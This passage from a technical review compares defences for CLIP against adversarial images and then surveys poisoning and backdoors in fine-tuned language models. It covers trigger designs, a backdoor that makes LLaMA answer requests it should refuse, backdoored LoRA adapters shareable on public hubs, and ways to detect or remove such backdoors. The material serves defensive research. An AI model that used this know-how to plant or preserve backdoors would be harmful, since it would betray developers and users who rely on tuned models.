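Three methods try to reduce this overfitting. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of them, CAPT, which trains deep prompts on both the image and the text side. Like FAP, CAPT combines a classification loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. It adds a second penalty for departing from the predictions of a frozen copy of the original CLIP, and adjusts the weight of the penalties during training according to how reliable the model is.

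The frozen copy should be a good guide for unaltered images, since ordinary CLIP recognises many classes that the training set lacks, but not for attacked images, most of which it misclassifies. Yang and colleagues trained with one, four and 16 examples per class and with the full training set. Averaged over these settings, CAPT beat the best earlier method on ImageNet by 7.5 points in robust accuracy and 16.9 in clean accuracy. These large gains are for classes in the training data, so they are not evidence of transfer to new classes.

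Zhao and colleagues' method, AMPT, replaces the single text prompt with several. They noticed that, for the same total number of trainable vectors, two or four prompts of 16 vectors were about four points more robust than one long prompt. AMPT usually trains eight prompts, or three on the largest datasets. A small network, the router, looks at the image's features and gives each prompt k a weight w_k, and the description of class j becomes

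T_j = Σ w_k T_j,k,

where T_j,k is the text encoder's output for class j with prompt k. Because the weights depend on the image, the result is no longer a linear classifier. It still uses only the features from the frozen encoder, so it can't separate images whose features collide. Zhao and colleagues start from the same robust encoder as APT, and their attack takes the prompts and the router into account.

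The gains on the training classes are small. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets at 4/255, using shared vectors.

| Training data | APT, PGD (%) | AMPT, PGD (%) | APT, AutoAttack (%) | AMPT, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples per class | 20.3 | 20.9 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| All | 23.7 | 25.9 | 19.6 | 21.2 |

More than half of the 2.2-point gain under PGD comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. APT scored 24.5% there under PGD but 29.8% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack, so the PGD figure looks wrong. Without EuroSAT, the gain is 1.1 points. With class-specific vectors, AMPT leads by only 0.3 points.

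Using several prompts improved transfer from Caltech101. On the nine other datasets, AMPT averaged 4.9% robust accuracy and 18.4% clean accuracy, compared with 3.4% and 14.8% for APT. But both of AMPT's averages are well below those for hand-written descriptions. If the new classes are very different from the training data, a developer with a robust encoder would do better to keep the hand-written descriptions than to reuse prompts learned by either method.

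Chen and colleagues' method, ADAPT, deals with shortcuts directly. It trains a target prompt, which the finished model uses, and a pool of decoy prompts, which it discards after training. At each step it attacks the images using the target prompt and picks one decoy at random. It trains the decoy to classify the attacked images correctly while making its descriptions as unlike the hand-written ones as possible. This is meant to make the decoy rely on shortcuts. The target prompt also learns to classify the attacked images, but with an added penalty,

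cos²(T̄_target, T̄_decoy),

where each T̄ is the average of a prompt's description features over all classes. The penalty is zero when the two averages are at right angles. In the toy example, the decoy settles on the shortcut and the target has to use the meaningful feature.

It is less clear why this works in CLIP, because the average description has little direct effect on predictions. Suppose that all descriptions have the same length, and write each one as T̄ + D_j, where D_j is what distinguishes class j. The difference between the scores of two classes is then proportional to

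z · (T̄ + D_i) − z · (T̄ + D_j) = z · (D_i − D_j),

and the average cancels out. A target prompt could satisfy the penalty by moving its average while keeping the same shortcuts in the differences between classes. In practice the same trained vectors determine both parts, so changing the average probably changes the differences as well.

Chen and colleagues tested ADAPT on 15 datasets and reported that it was substantially more robust on unseen classes than earlier methods. They also derived an error bound for new classes, which depends on how much the target prompt overlaps with the shortcut directions. Applying the penalty to the differences D_i − D_j instead of the averages would test whether separating the prompts removes the shortcuts.

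## Robust CLIP through prompts, low-rank updates or full encoder tuning

FAP's deep prompts can make an ordinary CLIP model somewhat robust without changing its weights. The main alternative is adversarial training of the whole image encoder. The most direct published comparison seems to favour prompts, but it compares methods trained on very different data. When both use all of ImageNet, full encoder tuning seems to be about seven points more robust.

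### Losses for the whole encoder

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022. It keeps the text encoder frozen and trains the image encoder to match attacked images to the text of their class. If f is the image encoder, x′ an attacked image of class y and T_j the text features of class j, the loss is

−log [ exp(s cos(f(x′), T_y)) / Σⱼ exp(s cos(f(x′), T_j)) ],

where s is a fixed scale. The attack alters the pixels to raise this loss, and training changes f to lower it.

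The loss depends only on the classes in the tuning data, so the encoder can lose features that other tasks need. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tuned CLIP with TeCoA on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered TinyImageNet images rose from 57.6% to 70.9%, but accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 52.0% to 20.9%. Ordinary full fine-tuning on the same images lowered Stanford Cars accuracy only to 42.1%, so most of the drop came from the adversarial training.

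PMG-AFT, by Sibo Wang and colleagues (2024), adds two penalties to TeCoA's loss. Both use the original CLIP as a guide, so that the tuned encoder keeps more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. FARE, the method introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs neither labels nor text. It minimises

‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²,

where f₀ is the original encoder and x the unaltered image. Shafahi and colleagues' feature penalty compared only unaltered images. FARE compares an attacked image with its unaltered version, so the same term teaches robustness and preserves the features.

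FARE should therefore lose less clean accuracy, and it did when Xing and colleagues tested all three methods on 16 datasets not used for tuning. Average clean accuracy was 61.5% for the original CLIP, 40.3% for TeCoA, 42.3% for PMG-AFT and 51.0% for FARE. But FARE was less robust than the other two methods, with a robust accuracy at 1/255 of 20.0%, compared with 26.5% for TeCoA and 28.8% for PMG-AFT. The original CLIP scored 2.7%. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tunes on captioned pictures instead, also reports higher clean accuracy for FARE than for TeCoA in nearly every test.

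Robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in tuning. Against attacks of 4/255, the TeCoA encoder tuned at 1/255 averaged 6.5% accuracy. Tuning at 4/255 raised this to 10.0% but lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

### Low-rank updates to CLIP

AdvCLIP-LoRA is meant to make CLIP robust while training far fewer parameters. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2025) adds rank-2 LoRA updates to all the weight matrices of both CLIP encoders. Each training iteration takes one or more gradient steps on the perturbation δ to raise the loss, then one step on the LoRA matrices to lower it. The next iteration starts from the resulting δ instead of a fresh one.

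As written, the algorithm averages the gradient for δ over the batch, so every image gets the same perturbation. A shared perturbation would be a much weaker training attack than PGD, which computes a separate one for each image. The code may differ.

Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is close to zero. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, which would give each set of weights a single worst alteration that gradient ascent finds. This assumption fails even for a linear classifier, whose usual loss is convex in the input. The proof also does not establish how robust the model is at that point.

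The table gives averages over eight datasets for a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, tuned on 16 examples per class. The budget is apparently 10/255 for FGSM and 2/255 for the 20-step PGD attack, so the last two columns can't be compared with each other.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 85.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, one attack step | 84.5 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
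| AdvCLIP-LoRA, six attack steps | 83.8 | 61.2 | 67.0 |

Clean accuracy drops much more with only one example per class. Ten attack steps raised average accuracy under PGD from 8.3% to 23.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 22 points.

The 16-example results look almost implausibly high. On the same eight datasets, also with 16 examples per class, FAP averaged about 39% robust accuracy against attacks with half the perturbation budget, and its clean accuracy was 14 points lower. FAP's model used larger patches, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

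The PGD attack used to test AdvCLIP-LoRA might have been weak. At 2/255, it left the LoRA model tuned without a defence with 31% accuracy on Caltech101, whereas a ten-step attack at only 1/255 reduced the original CLIP to 14.7% on the same dataset in Xing and colleagues' experiments. Tuning and patch size could account for some of the difference, but a test with AutoAttack would make the results much more convincing. The main experiments compare AdvCLIP-LoRA only with ordinary LoRA, so they can't show whether full encoder tuning on the same examples would do better.

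AdvLoRA, an earlier method from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024), targets image-text retrieval, in which a model finds the right caption for a picture or the reverse. It trains 2.8 million parameters and starts the LoRA matrices from values meant to make adversarial training easier. Mean recall averages how often the right match appears in the top one, top five and top ten results. On MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, adversarial training raised mean recall under attack from 60.3% to 76.1%. On the smaller Flickr30K, it rose only from 75.5% to 78.8%. The rank of the updates made little difference. These figures compare AdvLoRA with and without adversarial training, so they can't be used to compare it with full tuning either.

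### Prompts and full tuning in one table

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, compare full-encoder methods with prompts. Every method was trained against two-step PGD and tested against ten-step PGD, both at 1/255. The table below adds the tuning data for each method and separates ImageNet from the average over the other nine datasets.

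| Method | Tuning images | ImageNet, robust (%) | ImageNet, clean (%) | Other nine, robust (%) | Other nine, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 1.15 | 59.69 | 2.4 | 59.6 |
| TeCoA | About 90,000 from TinyImageNet | 18.89 | 34.89 | 21.1 | 33.9 |
| PMG-AFT | About 90,000 from TinyImageNet | 21.43 | 36.12 | 23.1 | 36.0 |
| FARE | About 90,000 from TinyImageNet | 14.00 | 48.79 | 17.8 | 46.6 |
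| FAP | Apparently 16,000 from ImageNet | 22.33 | 55.15 | 24.1 | 48.2 |

In their caption, Liu and colleagues list ImageNet as the training data for all these methods, but their figures for TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE are identical to those of Xing and colleagues, who tuned on TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet has 100,000 images in 200 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and Xing and colleagues held back a tenth of them. FAP's figures closely match Zhou and colleagues' results with 16 full-size images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

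FAP had an advantage on ImageNet because it had trained on examples of every class in the test. On the other nine datasets, it leads PMG-AFT by only one point in robust accuracy, but still by 12 points in clean accuracy. FAP used fewer pictures, but they were sharper and covered five times as many classes.

The training recipe may also have limited TeCoA's performance. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), later work got better results from TeCoA by training against ten-step PGD with a different optimiser. *Robust CLIP* reports that this recipe improved TeCoA considerably on ImageNet and other datasets. It also reports that FARE's clean accuracy was close to the original CLIP's, whereas FARE lost ten points in Xing and colleagues' experiments.

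A fairer comparison needs full tuning on ImageNet. The TeCoA encoder that Li, Guan and colleagues used for APT was fully tuned on ImageNet, and it averaged 32.1% robust accuracy at 1/255 with hand-written descriptions. The visual prompts that took 50 days to train on ImageNet used the same loss and averaged 25.2%. Both tests used 100 steps of PGD. The first average includes ImageNet, which probably raises it slightly, and the recipes may differ in other ways. But because the two results share a loss and a training set, they are better evidence about what to tune than the table above.

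FAP's narrow lead also depends on the attack. On Oxford Pets, FAP scored 43.9% under PGD but only 30.2% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. TeCoA scored 38.4% under PGD and 37.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness* (2024) reports an average of 26.6% for TeCoA over 16 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255, about the same as Xing and colleagues found with PGD on a similar set. TeCoA's robustness therefore seems to depend less on the attack than FAP's.

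None of these comparisons covers the setting where prompts should do best, in which a developer has only a few examples per class and no robust encoder to start from. Full tuning could easily overfit with so little data. To test this, researchers could tune the full encoder, LoRA weights and prompts separately on the same 16 examples per class, then attack all three models with AutoAttack.

### Defences at test time

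The methods with the highest robust accuracies in Liu and colleagues' table do extra computation on each test image. On ImageNet, their own method scores 58.42%, a defence called SCC scores 49.77% and Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack scores 38.41%. All three score far higher than TeCoA and FAP, but the figures can't be compared directly, because an attack that doesn't account for this computation is much easier to resist.

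Xing and colleagues noticed that attacked images are oddly stable. Adding a little random noise n moves their features less than it moves those of ordinary images. The counterattack first measures

‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

If the ratio is at least 0.2, the method treats the image as normal and changes it only by adding the noise. If the ratio is lower, as when noise moves a feature vector of length 10 by only 1 (a ratio of 0.1), the method takes two PGD steps that push the features as far as possible from their current position. These steps need no label, since the aim is only to move the features away from the position the attacker chose.

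Over 16 datasets, the counterattack raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered average clean accuracy by less than two points, although clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by ten. Adding the counterattack to a FARE encoder raised robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, but the gain with a TeCoA encoder was only 2.5 points. Xing and colleagues suggest that TeCoA makes the encoder too insensitive to pixel changes for a counterattack to work well.

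In all these tests the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that a counterattack would follow. Xing and colleagues describe how an adaptive attack could include an approximate counterattack step in its gradient, but report no results for it. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which reports an average gain of 52 points for a similar defence, also assumes that the attacker is unaware of it. *ATAC* (2025) includes adaptive attacks and describes the remaining robustness as "nontrivial". *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight test-time defences, whose robust accuracies on ImageNet range from 10.1% to 60.7%. Rankings like this could change completely under attacks designed for each defence.

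### Closed-loop prompting

Liu and colleagues' method combines trained prompts with computation at test time and keeps both CLIP encoders frozen. One small network turns the text features of "a photo of a ..." into visual prompts, which the image encoder processes along with the image. A second network uses the resulting image features to adjust the text prompt. The first network then turns the new text features into new visual prompts, and the model encodes the image again. The method repeats these steps for 32 randomly altered copies of the image and averages their scores, giving more weight to copies whose features agree.

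Most of the robustness seems to come from the random copies. On the texture dataset DTD, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 10.3% with one copy, 47.2% with four and 47.3% with 32. On Caltech101, a version without either network still scored 84.5% at 1/255, compared with 92.0% for the full method.

Random copies make PGD less effective because an alteration that works on one set of copies may fail on the next. An attacker can adapt by averaging the gradient over several random draws at each step. Liu and colleagues describe their main tests as attacks on the complete method, but their own results for this adaptive attack are much lower:

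| Tuning data and test set | Main test (%) | Adaptive, one draw (%) | Adaptive, four draws (%) | FAP, main test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, tested on DTD | 38.95 | 34.28 | 28.72 | 16.49 |
| ImageNet, tested on Caltech101 | 86.94 | 79.55 | 73.14 | 66.13 |
| 16 examples per class of DTD | 57.57 | 22.93 | 19.28 | 31.33 |
| 16 examples per class of Caltech101 | 92.01 | 68.64 | 60.37 | 67.33 |

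With 16 examples per class, closed-loop prompting drops below FAP on both datasets. FAP is deterministic at test time, so ordinary PGD already attacks the complete model, although AutoAttack would probably lower its scores too. The models tuned on ImageNet drop less and stay ahead of FAP. Part of their drop may come from the increase in attack steps, from ten in the main test to 100 in the adaptive one.

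Four draws may still be too few against 32 random copies. Restarting the ordinary attack eight times lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on Oxford Pets, so a single run clearly misses many successful alterations. Liu and colleagues report no adaptive result for ImageNet. The 58.42% is best read as an upper limit, and a stronger attack would probably lower it considerably.

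Their stability theorem doesn't change this. It bounds how far an alteration δ can move the final image features by

L‖δ‖ / (1 − q),

where L measures how sensitive the prompted image encoder is to its input and q measures how strongly one round of the loop depends on the previous one. They estimate q at about 0.0001, which makes the bound 1.0001 L‖δ‖. The loop therefore adds almost nothing to the encoder's sensitivity, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it removes any.

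The same adaptive attack was even more effective against R-TPT, a defence that tunes a text prompt separately for each test image. On Caltech101, R-TPT scored 45.8% under four draws at 1/255. It had scored 82.0% in an ordinary test at 4/255, though possibly with a different CLIP model.

### Reusing the tuned model

Full encoder tuning produces one robust image encoder that can serve many tasks. The tuned model still accepts new class names, and classification takes no longer than with the original CLIP. But the developer has to store a second copy of the encoder, and clean accuracy falls on most tasks. FARE's encoder should be the easiest to put into an existing system because its features stay close to the original ones. *Robust CLIP* proposes using FARE's encoder in large vision-language models, which pass CLIP's image features to a language model.

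FAP's prompts also work on several datasets when trained on ImageNet, and removing them restores the original CLIP exactly. Prompts trained on one narrow task are much less reusable, as the results for unseen classes showed. Ghiasvand and colleagues tuned and tested AdvCLIP-LoRA on the same dataset each time, so it is unclear whether its robustness carries over to other tasks. A developer can merge AdvCLIP-LoRA's updates into both encoders so that they add no computation at test time.

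Test-time defences can work with an unchanged CLIP, but they make every prediction slower. On a fast graphics card, closed-loop prompting takes 0.23 seconds per image with 32 copies and 0.09 seconds with eight.

A developer with several tasks can also combine the approaches by tuning one encoder fully and then training a small text prompt for each task, as Li, Guan and colleagues did with TeCoA and APT.

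## Poisoned training data and backdoored pretrained models

An attacker who can tamper with training can cause errors without searching for a damaging alteration to each input. Untargeted poisoning, such as flipping the labels of some training examples, lowers a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs but makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. The attacker can plant a backdoor in the task data used for tuning or in the pretrained model itself. LoRA seems somewhat more resistant than full fine-tuning to backdoors in the task data, but it is much worse at removing one from the pretrained model.

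### Backdoors in the task data

Liang and colleagues base their theory on the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the model's gradients for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′).

F is the model's output, and the gradients are with respect to the trained weights. If K is large, a training step on x also changes the output for x′ a lot. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel K stays constant during training, so the starting weights are enough to compare the tuning methods.

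When a layer receives the vectors z and z′ for two inputs, it adds z · z′ to the kernel under full fine-tuning and (Az) · (Az′) under LoRA, whose matrix B starts at zero. In BERT-large these vectors have 1,024 numbers, and a rank-8 matrix A reduces them to eight. With the usual initialisation, LoRA keeps eight directions at about a third of their full weight and loses the other 1,016. Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA scores lower on two information-theoretic measures, and they interpret the lower scores as a sign of a simpler and smoother learning process.

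Restricting tuning to fewer directions should make backdoors harder to plant but untargeted poisoning easier. A backdoor is easiest to plant when the gradients for triggered and clean texts are nearly perpendicular, because the model can then learn the trigger without disturbing its other answers. With fewer directions, gradients are less likely to be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions but 0.35 in eight. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the mislabelled examples to interfere with the clean ones as much as possible, so overlapping gradients help.

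These predictions are intuitions that haven't been proved. The argument for them depends on LoRA's gradients pointing in more similar directions, but the proofs show only that the gradients are smaller. Smaller gradients alone would just slow learning, which a higher learning rate can offset.

Liang and colleagues tested the predictions by tuning BERT-large on six two-class text tasks. In the main backdoor test, they added a string of punctuation to some training texts and changed their labels to class 1. On texts with this trigger, LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on tasks such as SST-2, and about as well on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The table gives accuracy under four other backdoor attacks, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

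| Attack | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 82.91 ± 6.77 | 89.14 ± 1.86 |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.34 ± 0.93 | 85.51 ± 1.79 |
| Poisoned texts with correct labels | 91.78 ± 0.47 | 92.39 ± 0.28 |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.37 ± 0.11 | 53.13 ± 2.35 |

The writing-style attack gives the clearest evidence in LoRA's favour. LoRA's six-point lead under several triggers is less certain because the results of full fine-tuning varied widely between runs. The instruction attack defeated both methods, and the resulting models labelled nearly every text positive.

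Higher ranks made LoRA less resistant to backdoors, as the theory predicts. However, Liang and colleagues trained low-rank LoRA at ten times the learning rate of high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, so rank may not be the only cause of the trend. Choosing a learning rate for each method is reasonable when comparing the methods at their best. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, doing so raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points and turned an inconclusive comparison with full fine-tuning into a tie. But isolating the effect of rank would require varying rank and learning rate independently.

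Initialising A with smaller random values also helped against backdoors. Under one initialisation scheme, raising the variance sixfold lowered accuracy under attack from 91.3% to 88.5% and increased the standard deviation from 1.3 to 6.4 points. Under another scheme, accuracy fell by only half a point.

LoRA's advantage was small on a generative model. Liang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on instructions, 2% of them poisoned so that a trigger would make the model answer requests it should refuse. Three attacks succeeded 87–93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85–89% after LoRA. The scores correspond to whole numbers out of 99 prompts, so LoRA's lead was six, four and two prompts. LoRA clearly doesn't prevent backdoors by itself. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into a LoRA adapter, which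 an attacker could then share on a public hub.

### Wrong labels in the task data

Liang and colleagues found that LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when training labels were randomly flipped. The gap was small on SST-2 and larger on QNLI and QQP, and it grew with the share of flipped labels. Low ranks did worst, with accuracy on SST-2 dropping noticeably at ranks below 16. The initial variance of LoRA's A matrix made little difference, contrary to the theory.

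Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, found the opposite. They tuned BERT on SST-5, a set of film reviews graded on a five-point scale, and on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions. The table gives the best accuracy during training and the average accuracy over the last few epochs.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Full, best (%) | LoRA, best (%) | Full, last epochs (%) | LoRA, last epochs (%) |
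|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% | 51.3 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| SST-5, 60% | 47.9 | 48.2 | 35.5 | 46.1 |
| Banking77, 20% | 88.8 | 89.2 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| Banking77, 60% | 78.2 | 81.9 | 58.5 | 77.5 |

The methods' best results during training differ much less than their final results. Full fine-tuning evidently memorises the wrong labels if trained long enough, while LoRA memorises them less easily. Kim and colleagues also found that wrong labels interfere more with learning from the correct examples in parameter-efficient methods than in full fine-tuning.

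The length of training could therefore explain the disagreement. Liang and colleagues trained for at most 10,000 steps of eight texts each, which is 80,000 texts if eight is the total batch size. QNLI has about 105,000 training examples and QQP about 364,000, so the models may not have completed one pass through the data on these two tasks, where LoRA fell furthest behind. In that case, full fine-tuning would have had little chance to memorise wrong labels, while those labels would still have interfered with LoRA. No one seems to have tested this by comparing both methods in short and long training runs on the same data.

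Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives a theoretical reason for LoRA's difficulty with memorising. A rank-r update to a matrix with d rows and k columns can't fit every possible set of labels once the number of examples exceeds

r(d + k − r).

A rank-8 update to a 768 by 768 matrix has 12,224 degrees of freedom, and a network with many adapted matrices can memorise more than a single update can. In Steele's experiments on AG News, ranks 2 and 4 couldn't fit all the wrong labels, while ranks 32 and 64 could fit nearly all of them even when 40% of labels were wrong. With 30% wrong labels, the best rank was about 8, which conflicts with Liang and colleagues' finding that low ranks are more vulnerable. Steele did not test full fine-tuning.

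Randomly flipped labels are also a mild form of poisoning. When 40% of Banking77's labels were wrong in a less random way, LoRA still had higher accuracy than full fine-tuning over the last epochs (61.8% vs. 54.6%), but its best accuracy was lower (64.5% vs. 66.9%). A developer who suspects that many labels are wrong can get much of LoRA's benefit by stopping full fine-tuning early, if some correctly labelled examples are available to determine when to stop.

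### Backdoors in the pretrained weights

The ranking is much clearer when the backbone already contains the backdoor. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors by fully fine-tuning models on poisoned texts, then tuned those models on clean SST-2 data. The trigger was a rare letter pair, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure. The attacker had either similar data (IMDB reviews) or the developer's own training set. The table gives the attack success rate after clean tuning, which here is the share of triggered texts that the model assigns the attacker's label.

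| Model and trigger | Similar data, full (%) | Similar data, LoRA (%) | Similar data, prompt tuning (%) | Same data, full (%) | Same data, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, letter pair | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 45.80 | 98.35 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 | 77.34 | 99.23 |
| BERT, structure | 67.88 | 79.32 | 91.32 | 87.97 | 98.38 |
| RoBERTa, letter pair | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 44.73 | 100 |
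| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35 | 87.09 | 97.76 | 27.53 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.45 | 71.10 | 80.60 | 79.24 | 97.91 |
| LLaMA, letter pair | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 35.97 | 100 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19 | 100 | 100 | 99.67 | 100 |
| LLaMA, structure | 47.19 | 70.85 | 95.05 | 92.30 | 98.57 |

With similar data, the attacks succeeded on average 43% of the time after full fine-tuning, 90% after LoRA and 96% after prompt tuning. LoRA kept more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning in every row of results. P-tuning v2, which trains vectors for every layer, kept less of it on RoBERTa, where the attacks succeeded 59% of the time on average.

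However, full fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. When the attacker had the developer's data, the average after full fine-tuning rose to 66%, and the sentence trigger in LLaMA survived almost completely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem when the later training is on different tasks. After a full update of Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and programming, a backdoor in sentiment classification still worked 67% of the time. Mixing in clean sentiment examples to preserve the model's accuracy on that task raised this rate to 100%, as did a method that freezes some of the parameters.

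*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports the same SST-2 figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA as Zhao and colleagues, so its results aren't an independent replication. On customer reviews, the average attack success rate over three models and two triggers was 55% for full fine-tuning and 96% for LoRA. On CoLA, the success rate was at least 98% for both methods with every model and trigger. But the attacker's target label in CoLA is "ungrammatical", and adding a stray letter pair usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so some of these successes may be correct answers.

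### Why LoRA leaves backdoors in place

Clean training data don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the model to stop responding to it. Full fine-tuning may still disrupt the response by changing the weights that produce it. LoRA keeps those weights fixed, so its update BA has to counteract their effect.

Luong and Chen argue that the main obstacle is the small size of the update, not its low rank. They analyse a linear classifier with weights W + sBA, where s scales the update. If σ_W and σ_BA are the two matrices' largest singular values, the correct label wins on a triggered input once

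s > (b/c) × σ_W/σ_BA.

Here b measures how strongly W favours the attacker's label, and c measures how strongly the update favours the correct one. If b = c, σ_W = 20 and σ_BA = 0.5, then s must exceed 40. In BERT and RoBERTa, LoRA's singular values were far below those of the pretrained weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen scaled up a trained LoRA update in LLaMA, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. Scaling the update by a factor of 128 also lowered clean accuracy.

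Fine-tuning with LoRA removed most of the robustness that image models had gained from robust pretraining, but it left these backdoors almost intact. This is probably because robustness requires features to stay stable under every small change to the input, and slight weight changes across many layers can disrupt that stability. A backdoor is one strong response to a specific trigger, so small updates learned from clean data may barely affect it.

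The choice of method therefore depends on whether the developer trusts the backbone or the task data less. LoRA is a reasonable choice when the backbone is trustworthy but the task data may contain a backdoor. Full fine-tuning is better when the data are clean but the backbone comes from an unknown source, though the developer should still look for a backdoor afterwards.

### Removing or detecting an inherited backdoor

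Training can remove much of a backdoor's effect even when the backbone is frozen. Luong and Chen's own method, RoRA, randomly drops a tenth of the pretrained weights during training, so that the LoRA update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the pretrained weights' main directions. After training, it scales up the update to match the pretrained weights' largest singular value. On SST-2, RoRA reduced the attack success rate for RoBERTa from 99.7% to 6.5% with the letter-pair trigger and from 87.1% to 17.1% with the sentence trigger, without lowering clean accuracy.

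*Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) also enlarges the trained weights and penalises unusually high attention to single tokens. It targets backdoors planted before the attacker knows the task, some of which force the model's output towards a fixed vector whenever a trigger appears. Without a defence, at least one of six triggers worked on 98–100% of texts after RoBERTa was tuned with adapters, LoRA or prefixes. For LoRA on SST-2, the defence reduced the success rate of one such attack from 100% to 9.0% and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 91.2%.

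Zhao and colleagues use the backdoor's persistence to detect it. They tune a second copy of the suspect model on the task data with random labels, using a parameter-efficient method. This copy's predictions have low confidence on ordinary texts but high confidence when the trigger is present, so the system rejects any text on which the copy's confidence is too high. For LLaMA tuned with LoRA, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero for the letter-pair and sentence triggers, and lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. Attacks that used sentence structure as the trigger were harder to detect, and their success rate fell only from 71% to 29%.
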